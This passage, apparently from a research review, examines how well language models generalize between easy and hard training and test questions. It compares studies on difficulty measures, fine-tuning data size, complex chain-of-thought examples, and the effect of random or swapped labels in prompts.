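IRT difficulty is only weakly related to most of the human difficulty measures in these benchmarks. Kordi and colleagues compared them by rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the questions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The highest correlations were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. Most of the others were below 0.3. In MATH, the correlation for the number of steps was −0.08, and in MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier for the models (−0.28).

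Some of these values are low because of how the questions were selected. The MATH problems all come from the hardest of the benchmark's five levels, and the ARC questions are all ones that two simple programs answered incorrectly. A narrow range of difficulty weakens any correlation with difficulty. A sample from all five MATH levels would probably show closer agreement between people and models.

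The mismatch can be large for individual questions. The hardest bin includes a third-grade ARC question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving, while an eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river is in the easiest bin. Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B both got the ball question wrong according to the answer key. Models of this size very likely know that the ball speeds up, so a wrong key or a quirk in the scoring may be responsible.

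A high-school statistics question from the hardest bin of MMLU-Pro is difficult for a different reason. The statistics is routine, but a model can do it all correctly and still choose the wrong answer by rounding down. The task is to find how many voters a pollster must survey for a 95% confidence interval with a margin of error of at most 2.5 percentage points. The standard formula gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.025² = 1,536.64, so the minimum is 1,537, but the ten options also include 1,536.

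School grade is a crude measure of difficulty because it records when pupils meet a topic, not how many get the question wrong. Studies that use real test takers' results allow a fairer comparison, and they also find weak agreement between models and people. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compares the probability that models assign to the correct answer with the share of people who answered correctly. The best correlations, on a set of intermediate reading questions, ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), the best correlations based on models' answers were about 0.33 for the US medical licensing exam and 0.39 for the physician assistant exam.

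Pooling the answers of many models, instead of using one model at a time as these two studies did, may not bring difficulty estimates much closer to people's. *RIDE* (2025) applied IRT to the answers of 35 models to mathematics problems and compared the resulting difficulty estimates with ratings on a scale that people use for competition problems. The rank correlation was 0.34. Kendall's tau was 0.25, which means that, ignoring ties, the two rankings agree on which of two random problems is harder only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

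The hardest bins of Kordi and colleagues therefore contain many questions that people can easily label, so the grid is more useful for choosing the mix of difficulty in a training set than as evidence about questions too hard for people to label.

### The earlier grid of Easy2Hard-Bench

In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) had already made a grid of this kind with seven training levels. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, on GSM8K and on problems from American mathematics competitions, and a small GPT-2 model on chess puzzles. Each GSM8K level had 120 training problems. They compared each model with one fine-tuned on the same number of problems of random difficulty, whereas Kordi and colleagues used the model's zero-shot score as the baseline.

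Results were again best when training and test problems were about equally difficult. On both mathematics sets, training on the harder levels generalized much worse than training on a mixture. The chess model transferred across larger gaps in difficulty. The plots look smooth because Ding and colleagues interpolated between the seven levels, but the curves pass exactly through the measured points and keep all of their noise. The GSM8K test had only 359 problems, or about 51 for each seventh of the difficulty range.

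Unlike Kordi and colleagues, Ding and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the competition problems from human performance. They fitted an IRT model to the percentage of contestants who solved each problem, as published by the organisers. The advantage of training at the same level as the test therefore also appears with a human measure of difficulty, at least one based on the success rates of real contestants.

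For GSM8K, ARC and Winogrande (a set of commonsense questions), Ding and colleagues estimated difficulty from the results of leaderboard models and checked the estimates against human judgment. Students saw pairs of questions and chose the harder one without having to solve either. The majority vote of five students matched the IRT ranking on 94% of the GSM8K pairs, 74% of the ARC pairs and 73% of the Winogrande pairs.

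These figures overstate how closely models' difficulty rankings match people's. The survey used only pairs of questions on which the models' average accuracy differed by more than ten points, and the researchers dropped pairs whose IRT difficulties were too close to separate. More importantly, they had searched for a subset of leaderboard models whose ranking best matched the human one, and this selection accounts for some of the agreement. The human and model rankings still differ on more than a quarter of the ARC pairs. Several students found the ARC and Winogrande pairs hard to rank, which suggests that people don't share a clear idea of how difficult such questions are.

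### Explaining the conflict with the 70–100% recovery

Several differences between the two studies could explain why Hase and colleagues found so much more transfer than Kordi and colleagues.

| Difference | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues | Tested on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty measure | Mostly human, two or three levels | Thousands of models, ten levels | Partly |
| Reported result | Share of the gain from hard supervision | Gain over zero-shot | No |
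| Training method | Demonstrations, probes, QLoRA | Fine-tuning of all weights | Only on other tasks |
| Models | Mostly base models, up to 72 billion parameters | Instruction-tuned, up to 14 billion | Only with demonstrations |
| Training questions | 8 to 160 | About 76 to 1,203 | No |
| Label errors in the hard questions | Possible | More likely, because of the selection | Manual check of samples |

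Kordi and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to the difficulty measure and the number of levels, but they did not repeat the experiment with bins based on human ratings. The correlations they report allow a rough calculation. The easiest 30% and the hardest 30% of questions by a human measure are on average 70 percentile points apart in the human ranking. If that ranking has a correlation of 0.3 with the IRT ranking, the two groups are only about 0.3 × 70 = 21 points apart in the IRT ranking, or roughly two of the ten bins.

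Much of the easy-to-hard generalization that Hase and colleagues measured may therefore be transfer between nearby difficulty bins, where Kordi and colleagues also saw the largest gains. GSM8K fits this explanation, because its correlation of 0.49 would put the two groups between three and four bins apart. When Hase and colleagues used human measures, easy demonstrations also fell furthest behind hard ones on GSM8K, by 4.5 points.

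This explanation does not work for the model-based measure that Hase and colleagues also tried. With that measure, their easy and hard groups were the easiest and hardest 30% of questions, judged by small models' performance, which put them about seven bins apart. Llama-2-70b still recovered about 80% of the gap on ARC with easy demonstrations. Having only three difficulty levels cannot explain this either, since transfer from the easiest bin on MMLU-Pro had already deteriorated five bins away. Something other than the difficulty measure must account for the rest.

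#### Different questions about the same scores

The two studies also define success differently. Suppose a model scores 60% on hard questions zero-shot, 61% after easy training and 61.2% after hard training. The SGR is 83%, because easy training gained 1 of the 1.2 points that hard training gained. In the grid of Kordi and colleagues, the same result is a one-point gain and looks like a failure to generalize. Both descriptions are correct. The ARC grid may be such a case if fine-tuning on any bin, easy or hard, barely improves accuracy.

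Finding out would require the scores of models trained and tested on different questions from the same bin, which are the blank cells on the diagonal. Without them, a loss of three points on the hardest bin after easy training could have two causes. If same-level training would have gained five points, the cause is the difficulty gap. If it would also have lost three points, the cause is the fine-tuning itself, as with the original MATH solutions. On MMLU-Pro, the contrast between near and distant bins suggests that the difficulty gap is the more likely cause, because neighbouring bins are a reasonable substitute for the missing diagonal.

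Filling in the diagonal, where the training and test levels match, would be simple for the larger benchmarks. Each MMLU-Pro bin has about 1,200 questions, enough to train on 600 and test on the other 600. Ding and colleagues kept separate test problems, so they have same-level scores, but they compare these with scores from mixed training rather than zero-shot scores. Each of the two grids therefore lacks one of the three scores that the SGR requires.

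#### Training method and type of model

Full fine-tuning gives a model more opportunity to get worse. The QLoRA runs of Hase and colleagues made only about twelve updates, while Kordi and colleagues trained in batches of eight for five passes, or about 75 updates of all the weights on ARC and 750 on MMLU-Pro. Some evidence from other tasks suggests that the method matters. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), Qwen models trained on 802 easier planning-type problems improved on harder ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did best. No study has yet compared demonstrations and full fine-tuning on the exam benchmarks with the same ten bins.

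Base models probably gain more from example questions than instruction-tuned models do. Part of the improvement in a base model such as Llama-2-70b may come from learning that it should pick the correct option, which an instruction-tuned model already does. That would explain why ten demonstrations raised Llama-2-70b's ARC score by several points, while fine-tuning barely changed Qwen2.5-14B's scores.

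Instruction-tuned models can still benefit from much easier examples, at least in the prompt, as the chat version of Llama-2-70b did with third-grade demonstrations. Kordi and colleagues did not fine-tune any base models, so their results don't show how fine-tuned base models would compare.

Results on synthetic mathematics problems suggest that a model can get worse at difficulty levels far from its training data even if it was not instruction-tuned and difficulty was not defined by model performance. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model that had not been instruction-tuned, and defined difficulty as the number of arithmetic operations in a problem. Training on relatively easy problems improved the model on easy test problems and made it worse on harder ones.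 This suggests that fine-tuning is the common factor in such losses, although these problems are much more uniform than exam questions.

#### Bin size and label errors

The ARC bins have only 117 questions each, but the size of the training set alone is unlikely to explain the flat ARC grid. Hase and colleagues trained Llama-2-70b with QLoRA on only 160 ARC questions of mixed difficulty, and its accuracy over all ARC questions rose from 85.9% to 89.5%. No study with this design has varied the number of questions per bin on one benchmark. The MMLU-Pro grid has the clearest pattern and also the largest bins, so more training data and more precise measurement could both have contributed to that pattern.

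Label errors could make transfer to the hardest bins look worse than it is. If the key is wrong, better models lose the point for choosing the right option, and the Rasch model treats their failures as evidence of difficulty. A model that improves through easy training may then score lower on such questions. Land and Bikel point out that the version of IRT with a ceiling can separate mislabelled questions from genuinely difficult ones. They compared how well a ceiling of 1 and a ceiling of 0 explain the answers to each question, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled. Some of the errors they traced originated in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro and passed into later benchmarks.

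Kordi and colleagues looked through samples from their hardest bins and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K, they identified five wrong labels in a bin of 132 problems, less than 4%. That is surprisingly few, given that Vendrow and colleagues discarded 26 of 300 GSM8K problems as badly written. At that rate, about 114 of the 1,319 problems in the grid would be bad, and many of them would be expected at the hard end. The two counts are not directly comparable, because a badly worded problem can still have an answer that most models find. But five wrong labels cannot explain a consistent drop across the whole bin, so label errors explain at most a small part of the drop on GSM8K. A full check of the hardest bin would be more informative for MMLU-Pro, where the decline is clearest.

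Correctly labelled questions can cause a similar problem if they mislead most models in the same way, like the polling question with its two nearly identical options. Ranking questions by how often thousands of models fail them puts these misleading questions in the hardest bins. Training on easy questions, where the answer a model initially favors is usually right, might strengthen its tendency to choose that answer, while training on misleading questions might weaken it. Both effects would raise scores when the training and test questions are close in difficulty and lower them when they are far apart, even if the models learned nothing about the subject. Repeating the experiment without the questions on which most models choose the same wrong option could test this explanation.

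## Transfer from hard to easy questions, and the effect of data quantity

Hard-to-easy generalization is a model's performance on easy test questions after supervision with only hard questions. In experiments, hard supervision sometimes improves performance on easy questions less than easy supervision does. This might be unexpected, since a person who can do calculus can also do arithmetic.

Hase and colleagues also tested Llama-2-70b on easy questions, with either easy or hard demonstrations in the prompt. Easy demonstrations gave better scores on some benchmarks and hard ones on others. Their GSM8K results allow a rough comparison of the two directions. On the hard problems, accuracy was 4.5 points lower with easy demonstrations than with hard ones. On the remaining easy and medium problems, the published accuracies work out at about 50.0% with easy demonstrations and 48.7% with hard ones,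 a difference of 1.3 points. Transfer from hard to easy seems stronger here, although a 1.3-point difference could easily come from the choice of examples.

Fine-tuning can hurt a model's performance more than prompting can. Kordi and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-14B on the hardest BBH bins made it worse at easy questions.

### Paired questions in ConsisEval

The easy and hard questions in these benchmarks are mostly unrelated, so a model may fail an easy question because it lacks a fact that none of the hard ones require. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, avoided this problem with ConsisEval, a benchmark of paired questions. The hard question in each pair should require all the steps or knowledge that the easy one requires, and something more. For example, the easy question is how many bedrooms John has in two houses with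 three bedrooms each, and the hard question is how many windows there are if each bedroom has two. Working out the 12 windows step by step includes finding the 6 bedrooms.

The easy questions are 298 three-step GSM8K problems, 164 programming tasks and 270 instructions with one constraint, such as a ban on commas. GPT-4 drafted harder versions, and human annotators chose the best draft and corrected it. The annotators did not always follow the rule strictly. In one published pair, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears, and the easy question is how many fruits he has (490). The hard question adds oranges, apples and prices, and the task is to find the total value of the fruit. Its solution does not add the number of bananas to the number of pears, so a model could solve it and still get the last step of the easy question wrong.

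The consistency score (CS) is the probability that a model answers the easy question correctly, given that it has answered the hard one correctly. For each pair, Yang and colleagues had the model answer both questions several times, which gave them estimates of *P*(*a*ᵢ), the chance of a correct answer to the easy question, and *P*(*b*ᵢ), the chance for the hard one. The score is

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\sum_i P(a_i)\,P(b_i)}{\sum_i P(b_i)}$$

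The score averages the model's chances of answering the easy questions correctly, with more weight on pairs whose hard question the model usually gets right. Suppose the model has a 0.9 chance on the easy question and 0.8 on the hard question in one pair, and 0.5 and 0.2 in another. The score is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 82%, compared with an ordinary average of 70% on the easy questions.

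When GPT-4 Turbo solved the hard question in a mathematics pair, it also solved the easy one 96.8% of the time. The figure was 83.7% for the chat version of Llama-2-70b and 57.9% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model. Much of the difference between the models follows from their overall accuracy on the easy questions, which was 96.2%, 70.5% and 34.3% respectively.

To correct for this, Yang and colleagues also calculate a relative score, which is how far the original score lies between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the model's accuracy on the easy questions, which is what the score would be if success on the two questions were unrelated. The ceiling is what the score would be if every easy question were easier than its partner by the same margin. In the example, the average margin is 0.2, so the ceiling is (1.0 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 88%. The relative score is (82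 − 70) / (88 − 70) = 67%.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 2,500 GSM8K problems and varied the share of hard problems, those with more reasoning steps. Both scores generally rose with that share, although a mix of 80% hard and 20% easy problems did better than hard problems alone. In prompts with one to four demonstrations, answers were also more consistent with hard examples than with easy ones.

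These results favour hard data, but a higher consistency score does not necessarily mean higher accuracy on easy questions, because the score also changes when the model learns to solve different hard questions. In an analysis of leaked test data, Yang and colleagues show that solving additional hard questions lowers the score on average, because the model tends to be weaker on the easy questions paired with them. Hard training raised the score anyway, so it probably improved accuracy on easy questions more than easy training did. Measuring that accuracy after each training mix would confirm whether it did.

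### Fine-tuning on easy, hard or all problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, compared accuracies directly. They treated levels 1 to 3 of the MATH benchmark as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard, and fine-tuned Llemma-7b, a model specialised in mathematics, on the easy problems, the hard problems or both. They used two sets of solutions, PRM800K (written by GPT-4) and MetaMath (written by ChatGPT). The published scores fit a split of the 500 test problems into 262 hard and 238 easy, which makes it possible to calculate the scores in the last column.

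| Solutions | Training problems | All test problems | Hard test problems | Easy test problems (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | All | 20.6% | 9.9% | 32.4% |
| PRM800K | Easy | 19.8% | 12.2% | 28.2% |
| PRM800K | Hard | 18.4% | 13.0% | 24.4% |
| MetaMath | All | 31.4% | 13.7% | 50.8% |
| MetaMath | Easy | 30.0% | 14.9% | 46.6% |
| MetaMath | Hard | 30.4% | 15.3% | 47.1% |

The scores are weak evidence for Sun and colleagues' conclusion that language models have trouble generalizing in both directions. On the hard test problems, training on easy problems yields two fewer correct answers than training on hard ones with PRM800K (32 against 34) and one fewer with MetaMath (39 against 40). On the easy test problems, training on hard problems yields nine fewer correct answers than training on easy ones with PRM800K and one more with MetaMath. The nine-problem gap is 3.8 percentage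 points on 238 problems, about one standard error of the difference between two independent scores of this size.

Training on all the problems gave the best results on easy test problems, by about four points with both sets of solutions. But it gave the worst results on hard ones, even though it included every hard training problem. The shortfall against training on hard problems alone was only eight problems with one set of solutions and four with the other, so it may be chance. The combined set is also larger than either half, so its advantage on easy problems could be due to the amount of data as much as to the mix.

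Results from reinforcement learning also conflict. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025), models gained 34 to 39 points on GSM8K when trained on its hardest tenth, but only 3 to 15 when trained on its easiest tenth, from which they soon had nothing more to learn. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), however, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better on level-4 MATH problems after training on levels 1 to 3 (29.0%) than after training on all five levels (24.9%).

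### The best difficulty at different data sizes

Liu and colleagues suggest that such conflicts arise because easy data works best when there is little of it, while harder data becomes better as the amount grows. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on the easy, medium or hard third of each of three datasets. They measured difficulty by the length of the written solution.

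| Training data | Test | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScience, 200,000 examples | MMLU | 53.4% | 53.0% | 41.2% |
| OpenR1-Math, 94,000 examples | Math500 | 61.1% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| OpenMath, 200,000 examples | Math500 | 71.7% | 70.1% | 69.0% |

The science result is the most relevant to exam questions. Training on the longest solutions gave a score about 12 points lower than training on short or medium ones. The score covers all of MMLU, so it doesn't show whether short solutions helped with the hard questions or only the easy ones.

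The medium third was best for OpenR1-Math, with about 31,000 examples per third, and the easy third was best for OpenMath, with about 67,000. Taken alone, these results do not suggest that harder data becomes the better choice as the amount of data grows. However, the thirds are defined within each dataset, so the easy third of one may well have longer solutions than the medium third of another.

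Varying the amount of data within one dataset is a better test. With small samples from OpenR1-Math, leaving out the 10% of examples with the longest solutions improved accuracy on Math500, but with large samples it reduced accuracy. Leaving out the shortest 10% made little difference with small samples and improved accuracy with large ones.

For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues divided OpenMath into seven ranges of solution length, from under 1,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 20,000. They drew eight samples from each range, with 1,000 to 128,000 examples, fine-tuned a model on each sample, and averaged each model's accuracy over three mathematics tests. For a given sample size, accuracy rose with solution length up to a point and then fell. With larger samples, accuracy peaked at longer solutions. Within each range, additional data helped less and less, and the gains levelled off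 sooner for short solutions. The pattern was similar in Llama-3.2-3B and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which benefited from a wider range of lengths.

The number of training updates also changes with sample size. Every run makes one pass through its data in batches of 64, so 1,000 examples give about 16 updates and 128,000 give 2,000. Small samples of long solutions may do badly because the model needs more updates to learn from them, regardless of how many different problems there are. Training on the same 1,000 examples for many passes would help to separate the two effects. The amount of text differs too, since a solution in the longest range has at least 16 times as many tokens as one in the shortest, but this should favour the hard data, if anything.

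### Synthetic problems with a fixed number of operations

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with iGSM, a program that generates grade-school word problems with any chosen number of operations. Each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. In one problem, a travel backpack has 7 calculators, a multi-day pack has 8 times as many, and a rucksack has 22 times as many hole punchers as the other two bags have calculators combined. The multi-day pack has 8 × 7 = 56 calculators, which becomes 10, so the two bags have 17 together. The rucksack has 22 × 17 = 374 hole punchers, which becomes 6, the answer. The problem also mentions irrelevant label makers and binder clips.

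The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 2,000 problems for each number of operations from 2 to 8, to familiarize it with this kind of task. They then fine-tuned copies of this model, each on problems with the same number of operations. They tested the copies on 50 problems for each number of operations from 2 to 20 and averaged the results over three runs. Again, training on problems of intermediate difficulty worked best, and the best difficulty rose with the amount of data.

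The scores at each test level help explain why. Training on easy problems made the model worse only at harder problems, but training on too few very hard problems left it worse at every level, including the easiest, than it was without fine-tuning. With more data, hard training began to improve scores on hard test problems, while easy training still gained little. In this experiment, then, hard-to-easy generalization failed when hard data was scarce, which is also when developers would want to rely on easy questions.

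### The generalization gap and the extrapolation gap

Liu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between two gaps. The generalization gap is the performance a model loses on new problems of the kind it trained on. It is larger for harder problems and shrinks with more data. The extrapolation gap is the performance a model loses on problems that differ from those it trained on. It is large when the training data is too easy for the test, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. The best training difficulty minimizes the sum of the two gaps. It rises with more data because only the generalization gap shrinks.

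They support this account with a bound from learning theory, which holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + C\sqrt{\frac{\text{KL} + \ln(1/\delta) + \frac{5}{2}\ln n + 8}{2n-1}} + C \cdot \text{TV}$$

Here *R*_test is the expected loss on the test problems, *R̂*_train is the average loss on the *n* training examples, and *C* is the largest possible loss. KL measures how far fine-tuning moves the model from its starting point. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the training and test problems differ, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). The square-root term corresponds to the generalization gap, and quadrupling *n* with KL fixed roughly halves it. The last term corresponds to the extrapolation gap and does not depend on *n*.

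The bound does not imply that harder data increases KL, and Liu and colleagues call their use of it interpretive. The bound's last term also gives no reason to expect a smaller extrapolation gap from harder training data in the iGSM experiment. The test covers 19 difficulty levels equally, while the training problems all come from one of them. Whether that is level 6 or level 14, 18/19 of the test problems lie outside it, so TV is about 0.95. The bound is also too loose to be informative, since it allows a test loss of at least 95% of the maximum. The evidence for the trade-off therefore comes from the measured scores.

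Results with dynamic fine-tuning also fit the idea of a trade-off. This method gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, in effect the easier parts of each solution. In the iGSM experiments, it did better than ordinary fine-tuning when the problems were too hard for the amount of data, and worse when there was plenty of data.

### How much of the disagreement this explains

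Solution length is a plausible measure of difficulty for OpenMath, because a much larger Qwen model solved problems with longer solutions less often. It may not work as well for exam questions. Liu and colleagues repeated their main experiment in science, using MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Kordi and colleagues found a negative correlation between answer length and difficulty in both GPQA (−0.17) and MMLU-Pro. But an answer to a multiple-choice question may be only a few words long, so these correlations don't show whether longer reasoning goes with harder questions.

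Liu and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with two measures of difficulty other than length, how improbable the solution was under the base model and how often the larger Qwen model failed the problem. The best difficulty again rose with the amount of data. The best problems were those the larger model failed less than 25% of the time when samples were small, and 25% to 50% of the time when samples were large. They did not repeat the science experiment with these measures.

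These findings are hard to apply to GSM8K because its problems cover a narrow range of solution lengths. Hase and colleagues let Llama-2-70b write at most 300 tokens per problem, a limit they chose to be long enough for the hard ones, so practically every GSM8K problem would fall into the shortest of the seven OpenMath ranges. Yang and colleagues' preference for hard GSM8K problems, with only 2,500 training examples, therefore does not contradict Liu and colleagues, since what counts as hard in one study would be easy in the other.

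The results of Hase and colleagues only partly fit the theory. They fine-tuned on 160 questions, so easy data should have had the advantage. It did on ARC, but on GSM8K it produced only half the gain that hard data did. A large extrapolation gap could explain the GSM8K result, but nobody has measured the two gaps on these benchmarks, so the theory could not have predicted which result would occur. The theory also explains little about demonstrations, which leave the model's weights unchanged and provided the strongest evidence for easy-to-hard generalization.

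Small training sets may explain why training on hard bins did so little for easy questions in Kordi and colleagues' experiments. They are less likely to explain the losses on hard questions after easy training, since more easy data would not close the extrapolation gap. The two studies also judge success differently. Liu and colleagues look for the training data with the best average score, while Kordi and colleagues look at each difficulty level separately. Training that helps a lot at nearby levels and hurts a little at distant ones can score well on average but still count as limited generalization when each level is judged separately.

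MMLU-Pro has enough questions for a small test of the theory on exam questions. Researchers could fine-tune one model on 100, 300 and 1,000 questions from each difficulty bin, with the same number of updates each time, and check whether the best training bin for a fixed test set shifts toward harder questions as the samples grow. A negative result would be inconclusive, because the smallest sample in the OpenMath experiment was 1,000 examples.

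## Experiments on the difficulty and correctness of examples in the prompt

When hard questions are difficult to label, developers can use either a few easy examples that are almost certainly right or a few hard ones that may be wrong. Researchers can study this choice in prompting experiments with little compute, because they can swap easy examples for hard ones, or correct answers for wrong ones, without retraining the model.

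### Choosing examples with many reasoning steps

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, proposed choosing the demonstrations whose solutions have the most steps. For GSM8K, they counted the lines in each training solution and put the eight examples with the most lines in the prompt. These examples averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 2.8 for random examples and 3.4 for a widely used set that other researchers had written by hand. They tested two OpenAI models with 175 billion parameters, text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002. Each cell of the table gives the two models' accuracies in that order.

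| Benchmark | Hand-written examples | Random or simple examples | Complex examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.1% / 61.0% | 49.7% / 60.4% (random) | 55.4% / 66.6% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 90.8% / 95.8% | 89.5% / 97.3% (random) | 94.2% / 95.8% |
| MathQA (mathematics) | 30.1% / 29.3% | 34.8% / 40.5% (random) | 36.0% / 47.3% |
| StrategyQA | 66.9% / 73.1% | 71.1% / 74.4% (simple) | 77.0% / 73.9% |
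| Date Understanding | 82.8% / 86.0% | 76.4% / 83.2% (simple) | 82.4% / 86.8% |
| Penguins (facts in a table) | 76.7% / 78.1% | 61.0% / 69.8% (simple) | 79.5% / 80.8% |

On GSM8K, complex examples beat random ones by about six points with both models. Fu and colleagues' largest gain, 18 points on MathQA, is relative to hand-written examples that do not come from MathQA, and random MathQA examples give 11 of those points. On StrategyQA, complex examples were 5.9 points ahead of simple ones with the first model and half a point behind with the second. For StrategyQA and the other two non-mathematical tasks, "complex" refers to the length of the question. Fu and colleagues had no written solutions whose steps they could count, so they picked the longest questions and wrote the solutions themselves.

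Smaller models did not benefit from complex examples. Flan-T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, solved 21.0% of the GSM8K problems whether the examples were random or complex.

A nine-step example also contains more text than a three-step one, so Fu and colleagues ran controls on 200 validation questions per benchmark.

| Prompt | GSM8K | MathQA |
|---|---|---|
| Eight complex examples | 58.5% | 42.5% |
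| More examples with fewer steps each, same total number of steps | 51.0% | 37.5% |
| Eight examples with the longest text | 57.0% | 31.0% |
| Eight complex examples with shorter steps | 51.0% | 30.5% |

They concluded that the number of steps per example matters most. The MathQA results support this better than the GSM8K results, where the longest prompt was only 1.5 points behind (three questions out of 200). That prompt also had about seven steps per example, so it was nearly as complex as the prompt it was compared with. The last row shows that the number of steps is not the only factor, because shortening the steps lowered GSM8K accuracy as much as replacing the complex examples with 24 simple ones.

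Complex examples also beat simple ones whether the prompt separated the steps with line breaks, full stops, semicolons or labels such as "step 1" and "step 2". The lead was 10 to 15.5 points on GSM8K and 2.5 to 8.5 on MathQA. But small changes in wording also had a large effect. In the same series of GSM8K trials, switching to complex examples added 5.5 points, and changing "Q:" to "Question:" added another 4.0.

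### Why hard examples can win when the SGR is near 80%

Hase and colleagues found that easy demonstrations recovered about 80% of the supervision gap on hard GSM8K problems. This is compatible with complex examples being clearly better, because the SGR measures the gains from both kinds of example from a low baseline. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) provides a rough baseline for text-davinci-002, which solved 15.4% of GSM8K problems when the examples showed answers without reasoning. Measured from there, the hand-written examples, which have few steps, recover (48.1 − 15.4) / (55.4 − 15.4) = 82% of the gain from complex ones. The complex examples still score 7.3 points higher, and a higher baseline would lower the percentage without changing that difference.

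The two studies have different results on GSM8K as a whole. Hase and colleagues found no advantage for hard demonstrations over all problems, while Fu and colleagues measured 58.5% with complex examples and 43.0% with simple ones. The studies used different models and also selected examples differently. Fu and colleagues took the eight most complex examples in the training set, whereas Hase and colleagues averaged over five random draws. A single set of eight examples can be unusually good or bad, so repeating the comparison with several complex and several simple sets would show how much of the 15.5-point gap is due to complexity.

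It is also unclear which test questions benefit from complex examples. Fu and colleagues write in their text that the gains are mostly on easier questions, with little difference on hard ones. But according to the caption of the figure they refer to, simple examples work better on GSM8K problems of up to three steps, and complex examples work better on complex problems. The caption is consistent with the results of Hase and colleagues, who found that easy demonstrations did slightly better on easy and medium problems and worse on hard ones.

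### Random and flipped labels

For multiple-choice questions, much of the benefit of demonstrations remains when their answers are random rather than correct. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the answer in each of 16 examples with a random one from the possible answers. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets. They ran each model both by scoring the answers given the question (the direct method) and by scoring the question given each answer (the channel method). Random answers lowered performance by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and 1.7 points on multiple-choice questions.

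Some random answers are correct by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every answer was wrong. On four multiple-choice datasets, including ARC, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, kept 97% of the improvement it got from correct examples. The type of text in the examples mattered more. Replacing the questions with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups.

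The average hides large differences between tasks, as Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*. They fitted a straight line to accuracy as the share of correct labels changed:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

Here *y* is the accuracy, *s* is the percentage of examples with the correct label, and the slope *β*₁ is the sensitivity to label errors. Across 17 classification datasets, the slope was about 0.31 with the direct method, so making another 10% of the labels wrong lowered accuracy by about three points. For individual datasets, it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate speech dataset. The slope was lowest on tasks that the models could barely do even with correct examples. A small drop in accuracy from wrong labels can therefore mean that the model was learning little from the examples.

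Yoo and colleagues also defined the ground-truth label effect ratio (GLER), the share of the gain from demonstrations that disappears when the labels are random:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{zero-shot}}}$$

Subtracting this ratio from 1 gives a formula like the SGR, with randomly labelled examples in place of easy ones. Comparing the two on the same test would be useful. If easy examples recover 97% of the gain on college questions and randomly labelled college questions recover 90%, the 97% is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the easy answers. Hase and colleagues did not run this control, though they tried prompts that show only the format.

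Wrong labels affect larger models more, at least when the errors are systematic. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the two labels in classification examples, so that "positive" became "negative" and vice versa, but scored answers against the correct labels. With all labels swapped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the model had adopted the reversed rule. Small models hardly changed their answers. Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31%, but their instruction-tuned versions did not drop below chance. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also reports that swapped labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse.

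Mistakes in exam answers rarely follow a rule like this. If an expert gets three of ten physics questions wrong, those errors don't form a pattern that the model could apply to an eleventh. Random labels are therefore closer to these mistakes, unless people repeat the same mistake, for example because of a common misconception. However, most evidence that random labels are nearly harmless comes from models that were weak even by 2022 standards.

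### Invalid reasoning in the examples

The examples for GSM8K include written reasoning, which can be wrong even if the final answer is right. Wang and colleagues tested this by rewriting the hand-written examples with invalid reasoning. In one of them, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one subtracts 32 from 42 to find that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts 6, a number that appears nowhere in the problem, to get the same answer.

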